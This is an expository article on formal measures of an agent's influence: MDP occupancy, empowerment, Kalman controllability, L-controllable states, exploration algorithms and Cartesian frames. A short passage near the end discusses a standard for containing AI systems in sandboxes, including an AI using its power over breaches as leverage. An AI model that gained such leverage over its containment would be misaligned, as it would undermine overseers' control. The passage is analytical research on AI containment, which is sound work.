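# Controllable States and Empowerment: Formal Measures of What an Agent Can Influence

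## Agents, noisy environments and the question of influence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a piece of software. Some of what happens after an agent acts happens because of its choice, and some would have happened anyway. Many outcomes fall between these two cases because most environments are noisy, meaning that the same action can have different results. Researchers who study animals, design robots or worry about powerful AI systems have proposed formal measures of how much influence an agent has in such an environment. All of these measures address the question of when a state that follows an agent's action was within the agent's control.

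A record of what happened to an agent does not show whether the agent could have influenced it. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes a laboratory procedure that isolates control. Two rats sit in separate boxes, each with a wheel at its front paws and electrodes on its tail. When one rat turns its wheel, the shock ends for both animals, while the other rat's wheel has no effect. The shocks start and stop at the same moments for both rats, but only one rat has any control over how long they last.

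Baratta and colleagues define control by comparing the probability of an outcome when the animal performs an act with its probability when the animal does not. If the two probabilities are equal for every act, the animal has no control over the outcome. If they differ for some act, the animal can make the outcome more likely, either by performing that act or by not performing it.

This works well as a yes-or-no test, but it doesn't measure how much influence an act has. An act passes whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 50% to 51% or from 0% to 100%. The test also gives no rule for adding up influence over several outcomes, or over a long series of actions in which the agent sees the result of each before choosing the next. Adding up influence in either case requires a model of the agent's surroundings.

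### Acting under noise

Most formal work on influence uses the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A modeller can always meet this condition by including the history in the state, as Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

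An MDP usually also includes a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a "rewardless MDP" instead. This is a natural starting point for measuring influence, because what an agent can bring about depends on the transition probabilities, not on how much anyone values the result.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or a distribution over actions, based on what has happened so far. A state is reachable if some policy reaches it with probability above zero. This condition is weak because it includes very unlikely outcomes, such as winning the lottery for anyone who can buy a ticket.

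Open-loop behaviour fixes the action sequence in advance, while closed-loop behaviour reacts to the states observed along the way. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) illustrates the difference with a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. If the two cases are equally likely, an agent that commits in advance to either "enter, then left" or "enter, then right" gets through half the time. An agent that enters, looks and takes the open passage gets through every time.

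An open-loop plan is a policy that ignores its observations, so letting an agent react never lowers the best it can do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use this reasoning to show that a closed-loop measure of influence is at least as large as its open-loop counterpart. The size of the difference depends on the environment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, expected it to be small in most scenarios and used open-loop sequences, which are much easier to compute. On the blocked route, however, reacting doubles the agent's chance of success.

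A modeller also has to decide how far ahead to look. With a finite horizon, the process stops after a known number of steps. If the horizon is infinite, modellers usually discount the future by giving whatever happens t steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

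Discounting can also be read as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step, which is often a more helpful way to think about influence. The agent can then expect to last on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The choice of γ matters because an agent with a slow but sure route to a state has a lot of influence over it on a long horizon, and perhaps none on a short one.

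### The set of reachable futures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair if one also wants to record what the agent did there. For states, the formula is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid s_0, \pi),$$

where π is the policy, $s_0$ is the starting state, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give an equivalent description. Stop the process at a random time, with probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step. The occupancy of a state is then the probability of finding the agent in it.

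Suppose an agent starts in a lobby with a door to a room it cannot leave, and let γ be 0.9. If the agent stays in the lobby, the lobby's share is 1. If it goes through the door at once, the lobby's share is 0.1, for the single step spent there, and the room's share is 0.9. Now suppose the door is faulty and each attempt to open it works half the time. After t attempts, the agent is still in the lobby with probability $(1/2)^t$, so even if it tries at every step, the lobby's share is 0.1/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.18.

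The set of reachable futures contains the occupancy measure of every policy available to an agent from a given state. With a working door, the lobby's share of occupancy can be anything from 0.1 to 1, because the agent can stay there as long as it likes. With the faulty door, the share can be anything from 0.18 to 1, so the noise has made the set smaller.

With more states the set has more dimensions, but *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as still a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Every corner can be reached by a policy that never randomises. Turner and colleagues keep only such policies, which reduces the set to a finite list. For one state in their case study, the list has two entries, because the agent can either stay there or alternate between that state and a neighbour. The list for a terminal state has only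 one entry, because the agent can never leave.

The flat faces come from a condition that *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls flow conservation. The share of time in a state must equal what flows into it from the starting point and from earlier steps. For an agent that keeps trying the faulty door, the lobby's share d satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × d, which again gives 0.18. Any collection of non-negative shares that meets the condition in every state comes from some policy. To recover that policy, one works out what fraction of the time in each state goes to each action. One can therefore study what an agent could bring about without listing its policies, which may be extremely numerous.

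The set also lets us compare two situations without mentioning goals. If one state's set contains another's, the agent is at least as well placed in the first state. This is the same as doing at least as well under every possible utility function, as Oberman (2026) notes in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a study of AI systems that can only give advice.

The ranking is only partial, because often neither set contains the other. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel, each of whom has an advantage the other lacks. Measuring influence with a single number requires weighing such advantages against each other. Measures that never fall when the set grows will agree wherever one set contains the other, but they may rank other pairs differently.

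### Measuring influence in bits

Some measures of influence come from information theory, which provides units for uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity X is the uncertainty about X before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The Shannon entropy of a fair coin flip is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, and it is zero for a coin that always lands heads.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about some other quantity Y. In symbols,

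$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Imagine a lever and a lamp. The lamp obeys the lever nine times in ten and does the opposite the rest of the time. If the lever is up half the time, the lamp is on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who can see the lever still faces a 90:10 gamble about the lamp, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

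That figure depends on how people use the lever as well as on how well it works. If the lever is up nine times in ten, the mutual information drops to 0.21 bits. If nobody ever moves it, the figure is zero, although the wiring is the same as before. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all possible input distributions:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

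The best input for the lamp is an even split between up and down, so C = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In communications engineering, capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably transmit information through a noisy channel.

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, so it does not distinguish causation from correlation. Umbrellas carry information about rain, for example, even though opening one does not make it rain. Salge and colleagues address this by using interventions. They set the action from outside, regardless of the circumstances, and compute the capacity from the probabilities of the outcomes. The transition probabilities of an MDP are already interventional, because they give the probability of each next state for any action the agent might take.

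### Three panels of buttons

A small example with three panels shows the difficulty. At each panel, an agent presses one button, and one of four outcomes follows.

| Panel | Buttons | What a press does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Button 1 always gives outcome 1; button 2 always gives outcome 2 |
| B | 4 | Button i gives outcome i with probability 1/2, and each other outcome with probability 1/6 |
| C | 4 | Every button gives each of the four outcomes with probability 1/4 |

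Each panel is an MDP with a starting state, a few actions and a horizon of one step. Because the agent presses only once, it cannot react to the result, so open-loop and closed-loop behaviour are the same.

Which panel gives the agent the most influence? On Panel A the agent always gets the outcome it picks, but it cannot reach outcomes 3 and 4. On Panel B it can favour any of the four outcomes, but it misses half the time. On Panel C all four outcomes are reachable, but the choice of button does not affect which one occurs. An observer who saw one press of button 1, followed by outcome 1, could not tell which panel the agent was using.

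Comparing the sets of reachable futures ranks Panel B above Panel C. An agent that presses B's buttons at random, each a quarter of the time, produces every outcome with probability 1/4. That is the only distribution Panel C offers, so B's set contains C's. The comparison doesn't rank A against B, because neither set contains the other. B cannot make outcome 1 certain, as A can, and A cannot produce outcome 3.

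The comparison does not rank A above C either. Someone who badly wanted outcome 3 would be better off at Panel C, where it occurs a quarter of the time whatever they press. That seems a poor reason to credit Panel C with influence, and Oberman requires any measure of power to track "steering, not luck". Ruling out luck still leaves the choice between A and B, which depends on which of the five main accounts of influence one accepts.

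- An agent's influence may lie in the states it can reliably reach, for instance the L-controllable states, which some policy reaches in at most L steps on average.
- It may lie in controllable outcome sets, meaning sets of possible worlds that the agent can ensure by one choice and prevent by another.
- Empowerment, the subject of the survey by Salge and colleagues, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its future states or observations.
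- Goal-based accounts measure how well the agent could attain many different goals, as do the POWER of Turner and colleagues and the individual power that Heitzig and Potham define in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).
- Baseline accounts measure how far the agent can move events from the course they would otherwise have taken, which is how Oberman defines the power of an AI adviser over the person it advises.

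## Controllable states as states an agent can reliably reach

The most direct way to describe an agent's influence is to list the states it can reliably reach. This has practical advantages over a single score. Each state on the list comes with a policy that reaches it, so anyone can check an entry by running the policy and counting the steps. Making the list doesn't require deciding how much each state matters. Giving the agent an extra action may lengthen the list but can't shorten it, because the agent can ignore that action. Someone worried about a particular state, such as a robot being outside its safety cage, can look it up.

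The phrase "at will" has an exact meaning in control theory for systems without noise, but it is hard to define for noisy systems because that meaning can be extended to them in several ways.

### Kalman's rank test

The engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), dated the first conscious attempt to formalise controllability to his own work in 1959. The theory is simplest for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the agent's input:

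$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + G u_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of n numbers that describes the state, $u_t$ is the input, and F and G are fixed matrices. The system is completely controllable if some sequence of inputs takes it from any state to any other.

Consider a cart on a rail, whose state is its position and velocity. At each step the position changes by the velocity, and the velocity changes by whatever push the agent gives. A push affects only the velocity at first, but one step later it affects the position too. The columns of the matrix

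$$[\,G,\; FG,\; F^2G,\; \dots,\; F^{n-1}G\,]$$

record the effect of a push after one step, two steps and so on. If n of these columns are independent, so that the matrix has rank n, some combination of pushes produces any state. The cart's columns are (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are independent, so it passes. Further columns never add a new direction, which means that an agent that cannot reach a state in n steps gains nothing by waiting longer. The engineers' association IEEE points out that this test needs only the two matrices and no simulation.

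Two identical carts driven by one motor fail the test. Their joint state has four numbers, but the rank is only two because carts that start together at rest stay together whatever the motor does. An experimenter who could only vary the motor's input and watch one cart could not detect the other. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) proves more generally that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely controllable and completely observable.

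Kalman's lectures distinguish reachability from controllability. In the usual textbook definitions, a state is reachable if inputs can drive the system to it from rest, and controllable if inputs can drive the system from it back to rest. A system that returns to rest in one step whatever the input is therefore controllable, even though its inputs have no effect. Later probabilistic definitions concern getting to a state, so they derive from Kalman's reachability even where the term used is "controllable".

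### Effort and noise

The rank test ignores how hard the agent has to push. The controllability Gramian supplies this information by adding up the effects of inputs over T steps:

$$W_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} F^k G G^{\top} (F^{\top})^k.$$

If effort is the sum of the squared pushes, the least effort that takes the system from rest at the origin to state x in T steps is $x^{\top} W_T^{-1} x$. Moving the cart one unit and stopping it takes an effort of 2 if the agent has two steps, because it must push by 1 and then brake by 1. With three steps it can push by a half, coast, and brake by a half, which takes an effort of 0.5. A motor with a tenth of the strength would need a hundred times the effort for the same trip, though the cart would still pass the rank test.

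Noise causes a more serious problem. Suppose the state is a position that starts at 0, and each step adds the agent's push plus a random disturbance from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. To reach position 5 in one step, the agent's best option is to push by 5, but the probability of landing exactly on 5 is still zero. The same is true of every other position, so no state passes a test that demands exact arrival.

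If the agent only has to land within one unit of 5, it has a 68% chance of succeeding. With the motor disconnected, the disturbance alone still puts the position in that range about 3 times in 100,000. So if a region counts as reachable whenever the probability of landing in it is positive, every stretch of the line is reachable without a motor. A useful answer must include a region together with a probability or a time.

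The time matters because disturbances accumulate. An agent that wants to be near 5 after 100 steps has an 8% chance if it plans its pushes in advance, and a 68% chance if it observes its position and corrects it at every step. Kalman's lectures connect this correction to controllability. The eigenvalues of a linear system determine how fast a deviation grows or dies out, and feedback can set all of them to any desired values if and only if the system is completely controllable. The rank test therefore remains informative when there is noise, because feedback can make every deviation die out in a system that passes it.

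### Four meanings of "can reach"

For a Markov decision process with finitely many states, there are four standard conditions on reaching a state, each stricter than the one before:

- some policy reaches it with probability above zero;
- some policy reaches it with probability at least p, for a chosen p between 0 and 1;
- some policy reaches it almost surely, meaning with probability 1;
- some policy reaches it within L steps on average.

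Checking the second condition requires the highest probability that any policy can achieve. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching a goal state g within k steps, starting from s. It equals 1 at g itself, and $V_0(s)$ is 0 everywhere else. For longer deadlines, the Bellman recursion considers each action, averages over the states it may lead to, and keeps the best result:

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

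A climber below a ledge can jump or climb. A jump succeeds nine times in ten, but a failed jump ends in a crevasse with no way out. A climb succeeds one time in twenty, but a failed climb does no harm. With one step left, the climber should jump, so $V_1 = 0.9$. With two steps left, jumping still gives 0.9, while climbing first and jumping only if that fails gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905. The best policy for any deadline is to keep trying to climb until the last step and then jump. It succeeds with probability 0.937 in ten steps and 0.962 in twenty.

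With no deadline, the probability rises to 1 because a climber who never jumps eventually reaches the ledge. Climbing takes 20 steps on average. Any policy that might jump takes infinitely many steps on average, since it has some chance of never reaching the ledge. The ledge therefore meets the fourth condition for L = 20 but not for L = 19, even though a single jump would probably succeed.

The average time to reach a state can be finite only if the agent reaches it with probability 1. In a finite MDP, any state that some policy reaches with probability 1 also has a finite average time under some policy. The bound L adds a limit on that average.

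### L-controllable states

Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, wanted a setting in which to measure how well an agent learns without rewards. Their agent has to learn to navigate, meaning that it must find policies that take it from a starting state $s_0$ to other states. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, define the target as follows. If $v_\pi(s_0 \to s)$ is the average number of steps that policy π takes to get from $s_0$ to s, the L-controllable states are

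$$\mathcal{S}_L = \{\, s : \min_\pi v_\pi(s_0 \to s) \le L \,\}.$$

Tarbouriech and colleagues chose "controllable" over "reachable" because "reachable" often requires only a positive probability of reaching the state. However, Gajane, Auer and Ortner (2023) call the same states "L-reachable" in *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*.

All of these papers give the agent a reset action that returns it to $s_0$ from anywhere. Without it, a learner could fall into the crevasse early on and learn nothing more. But the reset also changes what counts as controllable. Suppose one attempt takes k steps and succeeds with probability q, and each failure adds one step to reset. The average time to success is then (k + 1)/q − 1 steps. A climber who can reset out of the crevasse should jump immediately, reaching the ledge in 1.22 steps on average instead of 20.

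In a finite MDP with a reset, the first three conditions coincide for an agent at $s_0$, because the agent can retry anything that has a positive chance of success until it succeeds. Even a lottery win at odds of one in ten million becomes almost certain, though it takes about twenty million steps. Only the bound L then separates what the agent can reliably do from what it might get by luck. A list of controllable states that relies on resets overstates the control of an agent that cannot undo its mistakes.

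In that setting, a bound on the average time to reach a goal also makes long delays unlikely. The agent can reset from any state and start again, so it is never more than L + 1 steps on average from an L-controllable goal. Tarbouriech and colleagues use this to show that the probability of not reaching the goal within H steps is at most $2e^{-H/(4(L+1))}$, which falls exponentially with H and is about 1.3% when H is 20(L + 1).

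### Crossing states the agent cannot control

In a test environment from Tarbouriech and colleagues, L-controllability does not behave like ordinary distance. The environment has a starting state, a chain of states numbered 1 to 5, and six side states. The agent can move along the chain one state at a time, without fail. From a state on the chain, it can also try to skip four states ahead, which works one time in three and otherwise leaves it in place. A different action at the start sends it to one of the six side states at random, and every side state leads directly to state 5.

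Let L be 4.5. The agent can reach state 5 in exactly two steps through the side states, so state 5 is L-controllable. None of the side states is L-controllable, because the agent cannot choose which one it lands in and needs six tries on average to reach any given one. The quickest route to state 5 therefore passes through states that are not L-controllable.

This causes no trouble for an agent that already knows its environment, but it can make learning impractically slow. Suppose there were a million side states, each with two actions, only one of which led to state 5. An agent that knew the right action in each would reach state 5 in two steps. A learner would have to discover the right actions one by one, and it would see any given side state only about once in a million attempts. Twenty random two-way forks in a row are enough to produce a million such states. According to Tarbouriech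 and colleagues, Lim and Auer proved that discovering all L-controllable states can take a number of steps exponential in L or in the number of those states.

Their remedy was to count only routes through states that the agent already controls. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, give a construction of this smaller set that is easier to follow than the original definition. It starts with $\mathcal{K}_1 = \{s_0\}$ and grows one layer at a time:

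$$\mathcal{K}_{j+1} = \{\, s : \min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{K}_j)} v_\pi(s_0 \to s) \le L \,\},$$

where $\Pi(\mathcal{K}_j)$ contains the policies that reset whenever they find themselves outside $\mathcal{K}_j$. The layers stop growing after finitely many rounds, and the final set contains the incrementally L-controllable states.

In the test environment, with L still at 4.5, the first expansion adds only state 1. The second adds state 2 and state 5, which the agent can now reach in 1 + 3 = 4 steps on average by going to state 1 and skipping ahead. The next two expansions add states 3 and 4. The side states are never added, so the two-step route to state 5 never counts.

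If L were 3, state 5 would be L-controllable but not incrementally L-controllable, because the permitted route takes four steps. The incremental set describes what an agent can feasibly learn by extending its existing skills. It understates the influence of an agent that has a map of its environment or learned to navigate elsewhere, so $\mathcal{S}_L$ describes such an agent better.

### The cost of discovering controllable states

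Lim and Auer's algorithm, UcbExplore, finds the incrementally L-controllable states by testing one candidate at a time. It computes the most promising policy for reaching the candidate, runs it repeatedly, and accepts the state if the policy does well enough. DisCo, the algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues, builds a model. It keeps a list of controlled states, visits each one, and tries every action there many times. These trials improve its estimates of the transition probabilities and reveal new candidates. DisCo then estimates the shortest route to each candidate through states on the list, using optimistic values where the probabilities are still uncertain. If the nearest candidate is at most L steps away by this estimate, DisCo adds it to the list and repeats the process; otherwise it stops.

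Cai, Ma and Du (2022), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path*, improved on DisCo with the algorithm VALAE and proved the first lower bound on sample complexity. Chen and colleagues then used their layers to design another algorithm, LAE. The table gives the main term of each bound for small ε, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is the permitted relative error, m is the number of actions, N is the number of states that are incrementally controllable within L(1 + ε) steps, and b is the largest number of those states that a single action can lead to.

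| Algorithm | Source | Steps of exploration | Average time of the policies it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UcbExplore | Lim and Auer | $L^3 N m/\varepsilon^3$ | At most L(1 + ε) |
| DisCo | Tarbouriech and colleagues | $L^3 N b m/\varepsilon^2$ | Within εL of the shortest |
| VALAE | Cai and colleagues | $L N_{2L} m/\varepsilon^2$ | Within εL of the shortest |
| LAE | Chen and colleagues | $L N b m/\varepsilon^2$ | Within a factor 1 + ε of the shortest |
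| Any algorithm (lower bound) | Cai and colleagues | $L N_L m/\varepsilon^2$ | At most L(1 + ε) |

"Shortest" here means shortest among the permitted routes, and $N_L$ and $N_{2L}$ count the states that are incrementally controllable within L and 2L steps. The UcbExplore bound above is the one given by Gajane, Auer and Ortner, and Auer is one of the algorithm's inventors. The comparison tables of Cai and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues include an extra factor in this bound.

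For a fixed number of states, doubling L multiplies the UcbExplore and DisCo bounds by eight but only doubles the other bounds. To achieve this, VALAE works with every state it finds within up to 2L steps, and Chen and colleagues show that some environments have exponentially more states within 2L steps than within L(1 + ε). LAE avoids working with these extra states, but its bound keeps the factor b. If every state outside the next layer is clearly more than L steps away, LAE's bound no longer includes b and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

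The lower bound comes from an environment in which the best action is hard to identify. Suppose L is 10 and ε is 0.1. The agent first takes five steps on average to get from the start to a middle state. There, one action reaches the goal with probability 0.2 per step, and each of the others does so with probability 0.125. Choosing a wrong action raises the average total from 10 steps to 13, which is more than the 11 allowed. The agent therefore has to try all the actions often enough to tell a 20% chance from a 12.5% chance. As ε shrinks, the two probabilities move closer together.

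None of these bounds grows in proportion to the total number of states, though those for the earlier algorithms depend on its logarithm. An agent can learn what it controls nearby without exploring everything else, which is perhaps the best practical argument for describing influence as a set of states. Lim and Auer meant to allow infinitely many states, but Tarbouriech and colleagues found a gap in that part of the proof. LAE was the first algorithm with a valid guarantee for a countably infinite environment.

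The actual number of steps can still be large. Tarbouriech and colleagues ran DisCo and a strengthened version of UcbExplore on the chain with six side states, which has only 12 states in total. With an absolute error of 0.1 steps, DisCo needed about 374,000 steps on average and UcbExplore about 5.1 million. With an error of 0.8, they needed about 9,900 and 21,300. DisCo also found the shortest permitted routes in every run, while UcbExplore sometimes found slower ones.

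Other work relaxes the assumptions behind these results. *Autonomous exploration for navigating in non-stationary CMPs* (Gajane, Ortner and colleagues, 2019) lets the transition probabilities change abruptly and counts the steps during which the learner doesn't know enough to navigate. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) introduces a method in which the agent practises on goals of intermediate difficulty and returns a set of states it is confident it can reliably reach. One version of the method has a guarantee for environments that the learner describes with a limited number of features instead of a full table of states. In *SUN* (2026), a goal can be part of a state or a learned summary of it, so the approach can be used where exact states almost never recur.

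### How the panels compare as L changes

We can apply L-controllability to the three button panels by letting the agent press as often as it likes and return to the start after each press, counting only the presses. If the best button for an outcome produces it with probability q, the agent needs 1/q presses on average. That is one press for outcomes 1 and 2 on Panel A, two for any outcome on Panel B, and four for any outcome on Panel C. The agent can never reach outcomes 3 and 4 on Panel A.

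| Limit on average presses | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 2 outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| L = 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| L = 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Panel A gives the agent the most influence if L is below 2, and Panel B overtakes it at L = 2. If returning to the start takes a step, as it does in the work of Tarbouriech and colleagues, the outcomes on Panel B take three steps and those on Panel C take seven. The panels then overtake one another in the same order, but at larger values of L.

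The count also jumps at each threshold. If the buttons on Panel B hit their outcomes 49% of the time instead of 50%, each outcome would take 2.04 presses on average, and the count at L = 2 would drop from four to zero. Such a small change in the noise can hardly remove all of the agent's influence. Reporting the count for every L avoids this problem but gives only a partial ranking. Panel B has at least as many controllable outcomes as Panel C at every L, but Panel A has more than either for small L and fewer for large L.

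Sometimes the situation suggests a value for L. A robot whose battery lasts for one press can't reliably reach a state that takes two presses on average, so Panel A is clearly better for it. An agent with a whole afternoon can treat all four outcomes on Panel B as available.

An afternoon is also long enough for Panel C, which from L = 4 onwards has as many controllable outcomes as Panel B and twice as many as Panel A. But an agent at Panel C that wants outcome 3 can only keep pressing buttons until it appears and then stop. Outcome 3 still counts fully as controllable, even though it would have appeared whichever buttons the agent pressed.

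## Outcomes an agent can both ensure and prevent

The hand of a clock reaches every hour whatever the person watching it does. If a step lasts an hour, all twelve hours are L-controllable for the watcher once L is 11, yet the watcher controls none of them because they cannot stop the hand from reaching any of them. One response is to say that an agent controls an outcome only if it can both bring the outcome about and prevent it.

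In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) defines an outcome as controllable if an agent can both ensure and prevent it. The post belongs to a series on Cartesian frames, a theory of what agents can choose that Garrabrant developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Control in a Cartesian frame

A Cartesian frame is a table. Each row is a choice open to the agent, each column is a way everything outside the agent might turn out, and each cell holds the possible world that results. In symbols, a frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A contains the rows, E contains the columns, and a · e is the world in row a and column e. The table contains no probabilities, but a row can be a whole policy and a world can be a whole history.

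A set S of worlds represents a property, such as arriving on time. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. The controllable sets are those it can both ensure and prevent:

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a\,\forall e,\; a\cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a\,\forall e,\; a\cdot e \notin S\}$$

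$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) = \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing between two roads. The seaside road has a fine view, but clouds hide it, and rain both hides it and makes her late. The highway is always fast. Each world in this example is a number for how much she likes the result.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
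|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

By taking the highway, the driver can ensure any set that contains 5. She can't prevent any of those sets, because the seaside road also gives 5 on a cloudy day. She can't ensure any set without 5, so she controls no set.

Now suppose she discovers a country road that gives 6 in any weather. She can then ensure every set that contains 5 or 6, and prevent every set that leaves out at least one of them. The controllable sets are the eight that contain exactly one of the two, such as {5} or {6, 7}.

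More generally, an agent controls something exactly when two of its rows have no world in common. Controlling S requires one row inside S and another outside it, and these cannot overlap. In the other direction, if two rows don't overlap, the agent controls the set of worlds in either one. Control is therefore easy to lose. The driver with two roads would control whether she gets a 5 if she could rule out clouds, but the possibility of a cloudy day removes all her control.

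The result also depends on how much detail the worlds include. If they included the road as well as the driver's enjoyment, her two original rows would no longer overlap, and she would control which road she was on. Adding detail never removes control, because the rows that ensured and prevented a property still do so. But it can add trivial control, since any agent with two options controls which one it picks if the worlds include that choice. A list of controllable sets is therefore informative only about outcomes that someone has chosen to track.

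Someone watching a clock may have many rows to choose from, such as staying in the room or leaving, but the hand reaches three o'clock within twelve hours in every cell of the table. The watcher can "ensure" this outcome with any row and can't prevent it with any, so the outcome isn't controllable for the watcher. Someone with a key that reliably stops the clock would also have a row that prevents the outcome, and would therefore control whether the hand reaches three.

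### Why control excludes observation

In a Cartesian frame, an agent can observe a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. A property S is observable if, for any two rows $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent has a row that gives the same world as $a_0$ in every column where that row's result is in S, and the same world as $a_1$ in every other column. A driver who checks the sky before leaving has a row for "seaside if sunny, otherwise highway". If she has every such conditional row and the worlds record the weather, sunshine is observable for her.

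No set is both controllable and observable, as long as the table has at least one column. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose S is both, and pick any column e.
2. Some row $a_0$ prevents S, so $a_0 \cdot e$ is outside S. Some row $a_1$ ensures S, so $a_1 \cdot e$ is inside S.
3. Because S is observable, there is a row a that copies $a_0$ when its result is in S and $a_1$ when it isn't.
4. If a · e is in S, it equals $a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals $a_1 \cdot e$, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible.

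Garrabrant proves that the only exception is a table with rows but no columns. In such a table, every row both ensures and prevents every outcome, because there are no cells to check.

A driver can see her car's position and also steer it without contradicting the theorem, because the position she sees now and the position she steers the car to a moment later are different properties. If she could base her choice on a fact that her choice still determined, she could decide to do the opposite of whatever she saw. The theorem therefore suggests that what an agent can observe comes earlier in time than what it can control. The podcast episode AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) explains that Garrabrant's next framework, finite factored sets, deals with such dependencies without taking agency as a basic notion.

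### Comparing and combining agents

A morphism from a frame C to a frame D shows how C's agent could stand in for D's, with each of its choices matched to one that D's agent already has. It consists of a function g that sends each row of C to a row of D, and a function h that sends each column of D back to a column of C. The resulting worlds must agree for every row a of C and every column f of D:

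$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f,$$

where ⋆ gives the worlds in D's table. If such a morphism exists, D's agent controls at least as much as C's. To see why, suppose that row a ensures S in C. Then a · h(f) is in S for every column f of D, so g(a) ⋆ f is too, and row g(a) ensures S in D. The same argument applies to prevention.

There is a morphism from the driver's two-road table to her three-road table, which sends each road and each kind of weather to itself. Discovering a road therefore can't take away any control she had.

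An agent's control is harder to determine when the agent can choose between two frames. In the sum of frames C and D, the agent chooses which frame to use, and the environment specifies a response to either choice. Outside some degenerate cases, the agent can ensure exactly what it could ensure in C or in D. Garrabrant originally claimed the same for control, but withdrew the claim after Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments.

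Kumar's example has only two worlds, such as one where a lamp is on and one where it is off. In the first table, one row always turns the lamp on, and the other leaves it on or off depending on the column. The second table is the same with "on" and "off" swapped. Neither table gives the agent control of the lamp, because the agent can't guarantee "off" in the first or "on" in the second. An agent that can choose between the tables can guarantee either outcome. Two one-sided abilities can therefore combine to give control, and a list of each table's controllable sets would omit those abilities.

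### One-sided power

Effectivity functions, a closely related concept from game theory, predate Cartesian frames. An effectivity function lists, for each group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force whatever the other players do. If the group is the agent and everyone else is part of the environment, these are the ensurable sets. Wang (2026) uses effectivity functions in *Beyond Ability* to sort a group's power over a proposition into four categories.

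| Can ensure it | Can prevent it | Wang's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Full control | A dictator's power over a decision |
| Yes | No | Positive determination | A monitor who can trigger an emergency shutdown, as can other monitors |
| No | Yes | Adverse determination | A board member who can veto a motion |
| No | No | Full inability | One player's power over whether the coins match in Matching Pennies |

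In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Neither can guarantee a match or a mismatch on their own, but together they can guarantee either. If one group has full control of something, everyone outside it has full inability. The reverse doesn't hold, since both players in Matching Pennies have full inability, yet neither has full control.

Wang suggests full inability as a standard for containing AI systems. Under this standard, a system should be unable to prevent a breach of its sandbox as well as unable to force one, because it might use the ability to prevent breaches as leverage. Taken literally, however, the standard rules out even a perfect sandbox. If a breach is impossible whatever anyone does, every agent can trivially ensure that none occurs, so the AI falls into the same category as a board member with a veto. The clock's watcher likewise falls into the same category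 as the monitor with a shutdown button.

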